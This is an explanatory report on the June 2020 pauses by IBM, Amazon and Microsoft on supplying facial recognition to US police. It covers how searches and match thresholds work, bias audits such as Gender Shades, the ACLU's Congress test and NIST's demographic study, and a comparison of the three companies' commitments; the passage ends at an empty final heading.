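# The 2020 corporate pauses on selling facial recognition to US police

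## How police facial recognition works and how it is sold

Over four days in June 2020, three American technology companies pulled back from supplying facial recognition to the police. IBM left the general-purpose facial recognition business. Amazon barred police from using its Rekognition service for one year, which it wrote in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules". Microsoft said it would not sell to US police departments until a national law governed the technology. Amazon did not explain its timing, the Associated Press reported in *Amazon Suspends Police Use of Its Facial Recognition* (2020), but the announcements came during nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd, a Black man, in Minneapolis. Congress has passed no law on police facial recognition since then. Amazon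 later extended its pause "until further notice", and in 2026 Amazon and Microsoft still restricted police use in their contract terms.

Facial recognition software compares faces in images to estimate whether they belong to the same person. How a search runs and who supplies each part of it determine what a company withholds when it stops selling the software to police, and whether it can tell that police have stopped using it.

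### From a photograph to a lead

A typical search starts with a picture of someone the police cannot name, often a still from a surveillance camera. An officer uploads this picture, called the probe, to a program that searches a gallery, a stored set of photographs such as mugshots.

*Rekognition face matching*, a technical description from Amazon's cloud computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), explains how the software compares faces. The software finds the face in an image, cuts out the head and turns it upright. It converts the result into a face vector, a list of numbers that represents the face. Then it compares that vector with another and returns a similarity score, which on Rekognition runs from 0 to 100. Comparing the pictures pixel by pixel would fail, because light, angle and expression change from one photograph to the next. The gallery is also a set of face vectors, so in most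 systems searching a million mugshots means making a million comparisons.

A score of 99 does not mean there is a 99% chance that the two faces belong to the same person. The Congressional Research Service explains in *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) that the score does not measure certainty, and that scores from different companies' systems are not necessarily comparable. Amazon has confused the matter by describing the score, in AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence*, as a measure of how likely two faces are to be the same person, though it adds that even 99% is no guarantee.

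The program then ranks the gallery by score and shows the officer the top of the list. The FBI's mugshot system held more than 38 million searchable criminal photographs in 2019. A police agency searching it can request 2 to 50 candidates and gets 20 if it does not specify a number. An officer trained in face comparison reviews them and picks a likely match, or nobody. Anyone the officer picks is an investigative lead. FBI policy forbids police to act on the candidate photos alone, according to the *Biometric Technology Report* (2024) by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).

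Analysts often adjust both the search and the photo by hand. Vigilant Solutions' *Facial Recognition*, a guide for police from a company that sells them search software, advises analysts with a poor probe photo to ask for 200 to 500 candidates and to filter the gallery by gender, race or location. It also recommends editing the photo, for example by pasting open eyes over closed ones, and says the placement need not be exact. This may well bring better candidates to the top, as the company reports, but the score then partly reflects eyes that are not the suspect's. According to the same guide, the New York police's facial recognition unit handled more than 8,500 investigations, which led to over 3,000 possible matches and about 2,000 arrests, so most searches produced no lead.

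A lead can become an arrest in a few steps. Police often put the candidate's picture in a photo lineup and show it to a witness. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues recount the case of Robert Williams, whom Michigan police wrongly arrested, in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026). The search covered 49 million photographs and returned 243 candidates, of which the examiner chose the ninth. The researchers also tested how such searches affect witnesses. Students at the University of Notre Dame memorized a face, then looked at six photographs of other people. One was the closest lookalike the software could find in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. The students wrongly picked the lookalike 8% of the time with the smallest gallery, 9% with the middle one and 20% with the largest. All the photographs showed Black men, and the students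 had studied each face at leisure, so the exact rates may not carry over to real witnesses, but larger galleries probably produce more convincing lookalikes for them too. If a witness picks the software's candidate because of the same resemblance that produced the match, the identification does not independently confirm it.

### One face against one, or against millions

Police mostly use facial recognition for one-to-many searches, which compare a face with every photograph in a gallery without a claimed identity to check. This is harder than unlocking a phone, which uses one-to-one verification to compare a live face with the stored picture of the person the user claims to be. A stranger has only one chance of a false match in one-to-one verification, but every photograph in a police gallery adds another.

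Rekognition offers both, through its CompareFaces and SearchFaces functions. Amazon's pause covers only the feature it calls "face comparison", which scores one face against another.

### The similarity threshold

The similarity threshold is the score above which the software reports two faces as a possible match. The threshold determines the rate of false matches, which are matches between photographs of two different people.

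If the threshold lets through one false match in every 100,000 comparisons, a search of a gallery of 250,000 people returns on average 250,000 ÷ 100,000 = 2.5 false candidates. The chance of getting at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, where *f* is the false match rate and *N* is the number of people in the gallery, which here comes to about 92%. The formula is from *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests these algorithms. The last column below multiplies the false match rate by the size of the gallery in the Williams case.

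| False match rate | Expected false candidates, gallery of 250,000 | Chance of at least one | Expected false candidates, gallery of 49 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 25 | over 99.9% | 4,900 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.5 | 92% | 490 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.25 | 22% | 49 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.025 | 2.5% | 4.9 |

These are averages under a simple model. NIST notes that a significant minority of algorithms work differently, and with some of them the number of false candidates barely increases as the gallery grows. The false match rate also varies between demographic groups, so the gallery's make-up matters as well as its size.

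Raising the threshold reduces false matches, as the table shows, but increases missed matches. Suppose the man in the surveillance image does have a mugshot in the gallery, but bad lighting holds his score down to 97, while two strangers score 96. The officer would see all three men at a threshold of 95 and none of them at 99.

With good photographs, the trade-off between missed matches and false matches is small. AWS cites an outside laboratory's test of Rekognition on sharp, well-lit images at a threshold of 95. In the worst-scoring of six demographic groups, the software recognized 99.97% of true pairs and produced at most about 1.2 false matches per million comparisons. At that rate, searching a gallery of 250,000 would return an average of 0.3 false candidates. Blur and low resolution in surveillance stills remove the detail that distinguishes a face, so its score against the right mugshot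 falls while its scores against strangers can rise. Both kinds of error then become more common, and no threshold fixes that. In experiments with artificially degraded mugshots, *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) found that the quality of the probe affected performance far more than the composition of the gallery did.

Police can also search without a threshold. In a set of slides, NIST scientist Patrick Grother gives the example of a search that yields eight candidates, with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. The reviewer sees only the top candidate if the threshold is 3.0, but without a threshold sees all eight, including faces that hardly resemble the probe. DHS, DOJ and OSTP recommend a minimum threshold as good practice, but they also say investigative searches don't require one. The FBI's system always returns candidates.

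This matters most when the person in the probe has no photograph in the gallery. A system without a threshold will still produce a list, and every name on it will be wrong. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) describes the missing photograph as a central problem of one-to-many search.

The vendor can advise on all this, but the user decides. Rekognition's default confidence threshold was 80%. After the American Civil Liberties Union tested the service, Amazon's head of artificial intelligence, Matt Wood (2018), called 80% the wrong setting for public safety and recommended 99% in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*. Gizmodo asked the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, then Amazon's only publicly known police customer, whether it followed the advice. The office answered that it neither set nor used a confidence threshold. The Project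 On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, complained in *About-Face* that Amazon had given conflicting guidance on the threshold.

That leaves the human reviewer as the safeguard. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces, most of them strangers whom commercial software had wrongly matched. The volunteers accepted fewer than 10% of the false matches that passed only a loose threshold, but more than 20% of those that passed a strict one, because the strangers in the second group looked more alike. A strict threshold still reduces errors overall, since between those two settings the software's false matches fall about a hundredfold while the reviewers' error rate rises roughly two and a half times. But the volunteers also rejected a third of the genuine pairs, and they worked with passport-style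 pictures, one pair at a time. An officer with a grainy still and 243 candidates has a harder task, though training may help.

### A cloud service or a police product

Rekognition is a general cloud service that runs on Amazon's computers. Customers reach it from their own programs, a web console or the command line, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Image*. Microsoft's Azure Face is the same type of service. Amazon supplies no gallery of faces, so customers load their own photographs, choose their own match threshold and build their own applications around the matching. Washington County's deputies, for example, used Rekognition to search old mugshots. When the pause began, Amazon's website still advertised Rekognition for user verification, people counting and public safety, as Ramel noted in *Amazon Slaps 1-Year Moratorium on Police Use of Facial Recognition Tech*.

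A specialist vendor such as Vigilant sells a finished police product that includes filters, an image editor, a record of each edit, and access to commercial galleries as well as the department's own. Such a vendor almost certainly knows which police departments it supplies and could stop selling to them. Several other companies less famous than Amazon also sell facial recognition to police.

A cloud provider may not know which police departments use its facial recognition, or how. Andy Jassy, then head of AWS, told FRONTLINE in September 2019, nine months before Amazon's pause, that he did not think the company knew how many departments were using its system, Rekognition. Another Amazon executive, Teresa Carlson, said of government agencies that "we often don't know everything they're actually utilizing the tool for", Privacy SOS reported. Outsiders did not have a clear count either. Clare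 Garvie of Georgetown University searched public records and found only two agencies that had used or tested Rekognition, the Associated Press reported, while other news outlets wrote of many.

Jassy answered that people complain when someone misuses a service, and that Amazon had received no such complaint about law enforcement. This offers little reassurance, because someone wrongly flagged by a search may never learn that the search happened or whose software ran it. Police can also use facial recognition for a long time without disclosing it. In February 2026, Milwaukee's police department confirmed that it had been using the technology without a policy or the public's knowledge, according to WUWM's *Tech policy expert weighs in on Milwaukee facial recognition tech debate*.

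Police can also get facial recognition through a reseller. A software company can open an AWS account, build a search tool on Rekognition and sell it to investigators, which makes the software company the account holder. Marinus Analytics does something close to this with Traffic Jam, a tool that agencies use to find victims of human trafficking. Amazon's announcement in June 2020 named Marinus among the organizations that could keep using Rekognition. From the start, then, the pause depended on the purpose of a search as well as on who ran it, and there is nothing in a request to compare two faces that shows its purpose. AWS's law enforcement team has also promoted other companies' surveillance tools directly to police departments, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon's quiet rise as a power broker in police surveillance*.

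### What a voluntary pause is in law

Legally, each pause is a company policy or a contract term, and the company that wrote it can change it. Amazon's began as a four-sentence statement and is now in section 50.9 of the AWS Service Terms, the standard conditions for using the company's cloud services. Amazon revises these terms as it sees fit, and by May 11, 2026 it had replaced the version dated August 8, 2025 (AWS, 2025) with a newer one (AWS, 2026). A contract term gives Amazon grounds to cut off a customer who breaks it, but Amazon also decides whether anyone has. In its 2022 proxy statement to shareholders, Amazon wrote that it would suspend or terminate access to Rekognition "if we determine a customer is violating" its terms. A police department can also move to another vendor without breaking any term. A statute could bind the department whichever company's software it used, and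 no vendor could lift it.

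## Audits, campaigns and calls for regulation, 2018 to May 2020

By June 2020, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM had spent more than two years answering critics of their face software. Researchers had measured how much worse it worked on women and darker-skinned people, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had found out which police agencies Amazon was supplying. The companies updated their products, disputed some of the results and asked for a federal law, but none of them announced a general halt to police sales.

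### Gender Shades and its follow-up

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known study of the period, tested gender classification rather than facial recognition. Gender classification software labels a single face male or female. The study tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++.

Lighter-skinned people made up 80% of one standard set of test photographs and 86% of another, so software could fail on darker-skinned people and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers split in the middle into "lighter" and "darker".

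Overall error rates ran from 6.3% for Microsoft to 12.1% for IBM. For darker-skinned women they ran from 20.8% to 34.7%, while no product exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, the researchers checked the effect of image quality by looking separately at the South African members, whose portraits were good and who included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. The pattern held in this group, where Microsoft's software made no errors on men or lighter-skinned women but had an error rate of 23.8% on darker-skinned women.

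*Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference between a product's highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
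| Microsoft | 20.8% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5 points |

All three companies from the first study had released new versions by then, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. Buolamwini and Raji attribute the updates to naming the companies publicly. IBM and Microsoft both cited Gender Shades when they announced their updates, which supports that explanation. The contrast with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence, because nobody had tested those two in 2017 and they may have been improving as well.

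To get more varied photographs, IBM built a facial recognition dataset from pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr without the consent of the people in them.

### Amazon's reply to the audit

Amazon's software made no errors on lighter-skinned men but had a 31.4% error rate on darker-skinned women. In January 2019, Amazon's Matt Wood replied in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* that the researchers had tested the wrong feature, facial analysis, which labels things like smiles, glasses and gender. He wrote that Rekognition's facial recognition uses different technology and training data. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made the same complaint in its *Note to Press* (2019), calling the two as different as "apple trees and apple sauce".

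Amazon was right on this point. A 31% error rate in guessing gender does not mean that 31% of police searches go wrong, and much of the press coverage confused the two. POGO argued that errors in classification still make errors in recognition more likely. That was a reasonable suspicion in early 2019, but this audit could not confirm it.

Wood's other objections were weaker. He wrote that the researchers had used an outdated version of Rekognition, because Amazon had significantly improved it in November 2018. But the audit took place in August, so it tested the version customers were using at the time. He also described an internal test on more than 12,000 images that found no significant difference in gender classification across six ethnic groups, but he gave no error rates.

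Wood also said the researchers had not disclosed their confidence threshold, which can greatly affect the error rate. In its own version of the audit, IBM counted only answers given with at least 99% confidence and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Raji counted every answer and got 16.97%. Both figures are valid, but IBM's method leaves out the uncertain cases. In the original study, IBM's confidence scores had been lowest for darker-skinned women, so a high threshold hides some of the problem the audit was meant to measure.

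By the time POGO reviewed the dispute, 73 artificial intelligence researchers had signed an open letter accusing Amazon of misrepresenting the work and urging it to stop selling facial recognition to police.

### Amazon's police customers

Buolamwini and Raji had added Amazon to their audit because of what the ACLU disclosed in May 2018. ACLU affiliates in three states had collected marketing material and emails about Rekognition, partly through public records requests. According to the ACLU's *Amazon Teams Up With Government to Deploy Dangerous New Facial Recognition Technology*, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, and the city of Orlando, Florida, had become customers in 2017.

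Besides selling them access, Amazon advised Washington County on deployment and, under a non-disclosure agreement, shared its plans for the product. It also offered to introduce the county to other government customers and a body camera maker, and it promised Orlando free consulting. The ACLU asked both places for records of any public discussion before they acquired the service and for rules on its use, but neither identified any.

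The two customers used Rekognition differently. Washington County had loaded at least 300,000 mugshots and built a mobile app so that deputies could search them. More than 150 officers ran over 1,000 searches in 2018, according to Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies*, and police credited the system with dozens of arrests. Some of those searches used drawings of suspects instead of photographs. Orlando was still running a trial. The ACLU described software searching live footage from cameras across the city for "people of interest", but POLICE Magazine reported that the city's database held only the faces of a handful of officers who had volunteered.

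The ACLU and 40 other groups demanded that Amazon stop letting governments use Rekognition (Meyer, 2018, *Amazon and Google Are Cultivating Quiet Ties With Police and Military*). In June, Matt Wood of Amazon pointed to the company's acceptable use policy, which bars customers from breaking the law or violating people's rights. In July, his colleague Teresa Carlson told a security conference that the company had not "drawn any red lines" around sales to government, according to Privacy SOS's *Hear no evil, see no evil*.

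### The test of Congress

*Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes a test of Rekognition that the ACLU ran in July 2018 for $12.33. The group loaded 25,000 public arrest photographs into the software and searched them for every sitting member of the House and Senate, leaving the similarity threshold at Amazon's default of 80%. The software falsely matched 28 of the 535 members, or about 5%, with someone who had been arrested.

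If every comparison carries the same chance of error, the ACLU's result implies about one false match in 465,000 comparisons. At that rate, nearly half of all searches of Washington County's 300,000 mugshots for someone who was not among them would return at least one wrong person.

Nearly 40% of the false matches were people of color, who made up only 20% of Congress. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven among 28 matches less than 2% of the time. The cause is less clear. Black people are overrepresented in American arrest records, so Black members may have had more lookalikes in the gallery even if the software treated all faces equally. Police galleries have the same imbalance, so the cause hardly matters to someone falsely matched in a police search.

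Amazon blamed the test's confidence threshold. A spokesperson told reporters that the company advised police to use at least 95%, and a day later Wood recommended 99%. Wood reran the test at 99% on a set of faces 30 times larger and got no misidentifications, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018).

The rerun's result is plausible, because official portraits are good photographs, but the rerun did not measure how many correct matches the software would miss at a 99% threshold. Gizmodo described a slide from Washington County that showed a correct match scoring 96.03%, which an officer who followed Amazon's advice would not have seen.

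The bigger problem for Amazon was that police were not using 99%, so the ACLU's setting was closer to police practice than the one Amazon defended. In June 2017 Amazon and Washington County had jointly published instructions for searching arrest photographs with the threshold set at 85%, according to the timeline in ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test*. The county itself used no threshold, and POGO reported that the county's system returned the five closest faces however low they scored. When Gizmodo asked about this in early 2019, Amazon said that police who ignored the 99% advice were not using Rekognition irresponsibly.

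The ACLU's test left out human review. Washington County said it treated results as leads and did not allow investigators to act on a lead alone, and Gizmodo found no evidence of abuse there. The ACLU therefore measured how often the software would show an officer an innocent person, not how often an innocent person would be arrested, which would take several more steps.

Members of Congress responded quickly to the test. Privacy SOS reported that three senators wrote to 39 federal agencies to ask how they used facial recognition. Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Luis Gutiérrez and Mark DeSaulnier, all of whom Rekognition had falsely matched, wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, to ask for a list of the company's government customers.

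### NIST's study of recognition

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) examined for NIST whether facial recognition in general made more mistakes with some groups than with others, which neither Gender Shades nor the ACLU could establish. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from US mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

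NIST found that the rate of false matches often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With good-quality application photographs, the rate was highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. But several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs matter, although NIST did not investigate causes. With American mugshots, the rate was highest for American Indians and elevated for Black and Asian people. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men.

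The rate of missed matches varied much less between groups, usually by a factor of less than 3. In the mugshots, it was lowest for Black people.

The study's results partly support both sides of the earlier argument. Grother and colleagues wrote that the gender classification studies had not evaluated facial recognition but were widely cited as evidence against it. Amazon had said the same. But when NIST tested recognition directly, it found demographic gaps in most algorithms. The results also weaken Amazon's reliance on a single recommended threshold. Most systems apply one threshold to everybody, and with most of the algorithms NIST tested, the same threshold produced far more false matches for some groups than for others. It remained unknown whether this was true of Rekognition, because Amazon did not submit it. Wood had written that it could not be downloaded for testing outside Amazon's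 cloud.

The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, concluded that the technology worked far better across racial groups than the public had been told. This claim has some merit. The most accurate algorithms made few errors of any kind, and some developers, including Idemia and NEC, submitted one-to-many algorithms with no detectable difference in false matches between groups. But buyers could benefit only if they knew which algorithm they had, and NIST advised them to find out.

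How much these findings apply to police searches is less certain. NIST used no surveillance stills. When police search without a threshold, differences in the false match rate cannot change the number of candidates returned, so the outcome depends on the reviewer, whom NIST did not test.

These results are all historical. In NIST's ongoing tests, the leading algorithms now miss well under 1% of the people they should find in large galleries of good-quality mugshots, but many algorithms still produce more false matches for some groups than for others.

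### Employees and shareholders

In June 2018 the campaign against Amazon's sales to police spread to its investors and employees. On June 18 the ACLU and local groups delivered a petition with more than 150,000 signatures and a letter from nearly 70 organizations to Amazon's headquarters in Seattle. The same day, 19 groups of investors wrote to Bezos that Rekognition could hurt the share price and people's privacy. Three days later, Amazon employees asked him to stop selling Rekognition to law enforcement, writing that they "refuse to contribute to tools that violate human rights".

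Amazon kept selling Rekognition, and investors who objected brought proposals to the annual meeting in May 2019. One proposal asked Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to government agencies, and got 2.4% of the vote. Another asked for a study of the harm Rekognition might do to privacy and civil rights, and got 27.5% (Dastin, 2019, *Amazon facial recognition ban won just 2% of shareholder vote*).

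In late May 2020, two weeks before Amazon's pause, a proposal for a report on customers' use of certain technologies won about 32% of the vote at Amazon's shareholder meeting. This figure understates support among outside investors, because insiders, chiefly Bezos, held a large block of shares. When SOC Investment Group excluded insiders' shares from that year's results, support for a different proposal, on restricting certain products, rose from 34.9% to 44.0%. The same adjustment would put support for the technology proposal at about 40%.

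That was a substantial minority, but the proposal asked only for a report. The 2020 vote also covered more than the 2019 one, so the rise from 27.5% may not reflect growing worry about Rekognition. Shareholder pressure alone probably does not explain why Amazon stopped police sales in June.

### What the companies proposed

Microsoft was the first of the three to ask for a law. In June 2018 its employees protested against a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement, after the company advertised that its cloud could help the agency with facial recognition. Microsoft said the contract did not involve the technology. In July its president, Brad Smith, published an essay arguing that elected governments should set the rules for facial recognition and calling on Congress to appoint a bipartisan expert commission.

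In a second essay in December 2018, Smith proposed laws that would make vendors explain the limits of their software and open it to independent testing. Trained people would have to review results before anyone used them to make a consequential decision, and businesses would have to post notices where they used the technology. Police would need a court order to follow a particular person through public places, except in an emergency. Smith worried about a commercial race to the bottom, in which any company that turned down harmful business would lose it to a competitor.

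Smith opposed a ban on facial recognition. When the European Union considered a temporary one in January 2020, he compared it to using a meat cleaver where a scalpel would do. Microsoft preferred to judge each sale individually. Smith said in 2019 that the company had refused to supply a California police agency that wanted to run facial recognition from officers' cars and body cameras. But emails released in June 2020 showed that Microsoft had also been pitching the technology to the Drug Enforcement Administration. The company supported a law on government use of facial recognition that passed in Washington, its home state, in March 2020.

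Google announced in December 2018 that its cloud business would not offer a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through important technology and policy questions. This resembles the later pauses, but Google had no such service to withdraw and no police customers to lose, and it did not say how it would decide that the questions had been resolved. In June 2019, the body camera maker Axon made a similar decision about face matching on its cameras.

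Amazon published its proposals in February 2019, a few weeks after the dispute over the follow-up audit. In AWS's *Some Thoughts on Facial Recognition Legislation*, its policy chief Michael Punke listed five guidelines for lawmakers:

1. Users of facial recognition should obey existing law, including civil rights law.
2. A person should review any match before police act on it.
3. Police should use a 99% threshold when they identify people.
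4. Police should publish regular reports on how they use the technology.
5. Public and commercial premises should put up notices where they combine it with video surveillance.

Punke wrote that nobody should ban a new technology because of its potential misuse. He also complained that outside testers had refused to share their data and methods. POGO called this false in the case of the MIT audit, whose method had been public for about a year.

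Amazon's leaders repeated the request for a law in 2019. In June, Andy Jassy said he welcomed federal legislation against misuse, and Microsoft and Google had already called for national rules, according to Hellmann (2019), in *Amazon speaks out in favor of regulating facial-recognition technology*. In September, Bezos said Amazon's policy team was working on regulation. The company released no details of its draft, according to *Amazon Prepares for a Crackdown*.

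In November 2019, seven months before it left the facial recognition business, IBM set out a position it called "precision regulation". It opposed blanket bans and wanted lawmakers to regulate each use according to its risk, because unlocking a phone carries much less risk than searching a crowd. IBM argued that police should be able to keep using the technology under rules, including public reporting. It also proposed notice and consent when businesses use faces to verify identity, and export controls to keep the technology from governments that would abuse it.

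### A search for rules, or for mild rules

On the more generous of two readings, the companies called for laws because they could not solve the problem alone. Smith made a good point about a race to the bottom. If Microsoft turns away a police department and a competitor supplies it, Microsoft loses a sale and the public gains nothing. A law would bind both companies. It could also settle questions that a vendor has little authority to decide for its customers. Wood suggested in July 2018 that the government might specify the confidence level police should use, which would have been a real change from how Washington County used Rekognition.

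The more suspicious reading is that the companies wanted a law mild enough to protect their sales. The ACLU had been asking Congress for a moratorium on police use since July 2018, and San Francisco banned its city agencies from using the technology in May 2019. A national law with notices and transparency reports was moderate compared with a moratorium or a ban, and the companies assumed in all their proposals that police would keep buying the technology. Bezos was fairly open about the commercial appeal, saying regulation would bring a stability that was "probably healthy for the whole industry", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon announces facial recognition support after own technology faces privacy concerns* (2019).

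Amazon's record fits the suspicious reading better. Its guidelines put almost all the duties on customers rather than vendors. The first is that people should obey laws that already bind them, and the third restates Amazon's own advice as a recommendation, with no penalty for ignoring it. TechRadar's *Amazon offers suggestions on facial recognition guidance* reports that Amazon hesitated to support a bill Washington State considered in 2019 because of one of its provisions. Still, the guidelines had some substance, since mandatory public reports would have exposed police use that Amazon was refusing to disclose.

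Microsoft's motives are harder to judge. A court order requirement would have ruled out some uses that police wanted, and independent testing would have burdened Microsoft itself. Testing would have been a heavier burden for Amazon, whose software had just done far worse in the follow-up audit and which had not submitted Rekognition to NIST. Microsoft may have sincerely wanted these rules and also noticed that they would hurt a competitor more. IBM's proposals were narrow, but there is too little other evidence to judge its motives.

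Looking at what a company gave up while it waited for a law would distinguish the two readings. Until June 2020, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM could call for legislation and keep selling to police, so they gave up very little by asking for a law.

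## What IBM, Amazon and Microsoft promised in June 2020

George Floyd died on May 25, 2020, two weeks before IBM's announcement, after a white Minneapolis police officer knelt on his neck. The protests that followed drew attention to police tools that might harm Black people, including facial recognition, though it had played no part in Floyd's death. They also drew large crowds whom police might want to identify. Most jurisdictions did not require police departments to acknowledge using such tools, the privacy advocate Albert Fox Cahn said in Consumer Reports' *Big Tech Backs Away From Supplying Facial Recognition to Police*. Outsiders therefore had little chance of learning whether police were using them to identify protesters.

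### Four days in June

IBM went first, on June 8. Arvind Krishna, its chief executive since April, wrote to five Democrats in Congress, whose party had just introduced a police reform bill that would restrict facial recognition on body camera footage. Most of the letter, which Bernoff reprints in *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*, is about police misconduct and job training, but Krishna also wrote that "IBM no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software."

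IBM decided to leave the business before the protests began. A company representative said IBM had reached the decision over months and had already told customers, according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). Floyd's death probably explains why IBM announced its exit that week, in a letter about racial justice, but not why it left.

Amazon followed on Wednesday, June 10, with a short blog post. It wrote that Congress had appeared ready to regulate "in recent days", but did not mention Floyd or the protests. Jake Laperruque of the Project On Government Oversight was surprised, because Amazon had been hostile to research that found flaws in Rekognition. He thought the outcry over policing was the only reason Amazon had changed course, according to The Nation Thailand's *Amazon bans police use of its facial-recognition technology for a year* (2020).

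Microsoft was now the only one of the three companies that had not made a commitment. On the day of Amazon's post, a piece carried by the ACLU of Florida set out the ACLU's complaint that Microsoft had issued statements supporting Black Lives Matter but had not stopped offering its face software to police. Joy Buolamwini, who had led the Gender Shades study, also called on the company to take a stand. About 250 Microsoft employees had reportedly signed an internal letter asking it to end its police contracts, according to Consumer Reports' *IBM Exits Facial Recognition Business, Citing Concerns Over Racial Bias*.

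Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, responded on June 11 in a live interview with *The Washington Post*. He said Microsoft did not sell facial recognition to US police departments and would not do so "until we have a national law in place grounded in human rights", according to the transcript in Bekker (2020), *Under Pressure, Microsoft Steps Further From Facial Recognition for Police*. He praised IBM and Amazon and called Amazon's decision similar to his own.

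The next day President Trump retweeted a demand from Richard Grenell, his former acting director of national intelligence, that the government bar Microsoft from federal contracts for refusing to sell facial recognition to police, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Retweets Call for Microsoft Ban From Federal Contracts* (2020). Microsoft had no such sales to lose, but its federal contracts were a much more valuable business.

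### The three announcements compared

The table sets out what the companies committed to that week, including what IBM's representative told reporters.

| | IBM | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Exit | Pause with a fixed term | Conditional pause |
| Product covered | "General purpose" facial recognition and analysis software | "Amazon's facial recognition technology" (Rekognition) | Facial recognition technology |
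| What stops | Marketing, sales and updates | Police use | Sales |
| Customers covered | All | "Police", undefined | US police departments |
| Duration | No end date | One year | Until the condition is met |
| Condition for ending | None | None, though Amazon hoped Congress would act | A national law "grounded in human rights" |
| Exceptions | Support for existing clients as needed | Groups seeking trafficking victims and missing children | None stated |
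| Who judges whether the condition is met | No condition to judge | No condition to judge | Not stated, so in practice Microsoft |
| Means of enforcement | None announced; IBM controls its own sales | None announced; Amazon can cut off customers | None announced; Microsoft controls its own sales |

IBM's exit was the broadest of the three. It applied to every customer, and it included facial analysis, the kind of software that Gender Shades had tested. IBM told Consumer Reports that it might keep working on software that recognizes objects but not people.

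Krishna weakened the promise by not defining "general purpose". The natural reading is that IBM would stop selling a ready-made product that customers could apply to any faces they liked, but could still build a system for one customer and one purpose. Liberty Investigates' *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* reported that IBM later used the phrase to defend a British contract to match faces for law enforcement. Krishna also wrote only that IBM "no longer offers" the software, which did not commit the company to staying out of the market in future.

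Krishna also said IBM opposed the use of any vendor's technology for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic human rights. That list doesn't clearly cover an ordinary search of mugshots for a burglary suspect. But he called for a national dialogue on "whether and how" police should use facial recognition. The "whether" was a change for IBM, which had argued seven months earlier that police should be able to keep using it under rules.

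Amazon banned police "use", although many people described its decision as a halt to sales. The difference matters for customers who already had access, such as Washington County, which had loaded its mugshots years before. A halt to new sales might have left the county free to keep searching them. Amazon's contract terms limit the pause to face comparison, but its blog post didn't.

Amazon left its list of exceptions open-ended, writing that it would continue to serve "organizations like" the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children, Marinus Analytics, and Thorn, a nonprofit that fights child sexual abuse. Because Marinus's customers include investigators, its inclusion probably allowed some police work to continue.

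Microsoft described the law it was waiting for in two ways. Smith said in the interview that the company would wait for a national law grounded in human rights. In writing, according to BuzzFeed News, the company said it would wait for a "strong" national law. Smith also used the word "strong" in the interview, but he was describing the law he wanted Congress to pass, not the one that would end the pause. Microsoft defined neither term.

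Microsoft's earlier lobbying is the best guide to what it meant by a law that protected human rights. It had supported the law that Washington State passed in March 2020. A state senator who also worked for Microsoft wrote that law, which restricts police use of facial recognition but doesn't ban it, and many privacy experts thought it too weak. In California, the ACLU and its allies had just defeated another bill that Microsoft backed. Responding to Microsoft's pledge, the ACLU of Northern California asked the company to stop promoting bills that would "legitimize and expand" police use. The ACLU could therefore also ask for a law that protected human rights but want a very different one from Microsoft's.

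Microsoft also promised only not to "sell" the technology, which left out free trials and demonstrations. For uses other than policing in the United States, Smith offered "additional review factors" without saying what they were. A Microsoft committee already reviewed whether to sell facial recognition to particular customers, but the company would not publish the committee's criteria, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police*.

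### If Congress passed a weak law, a strong law or none

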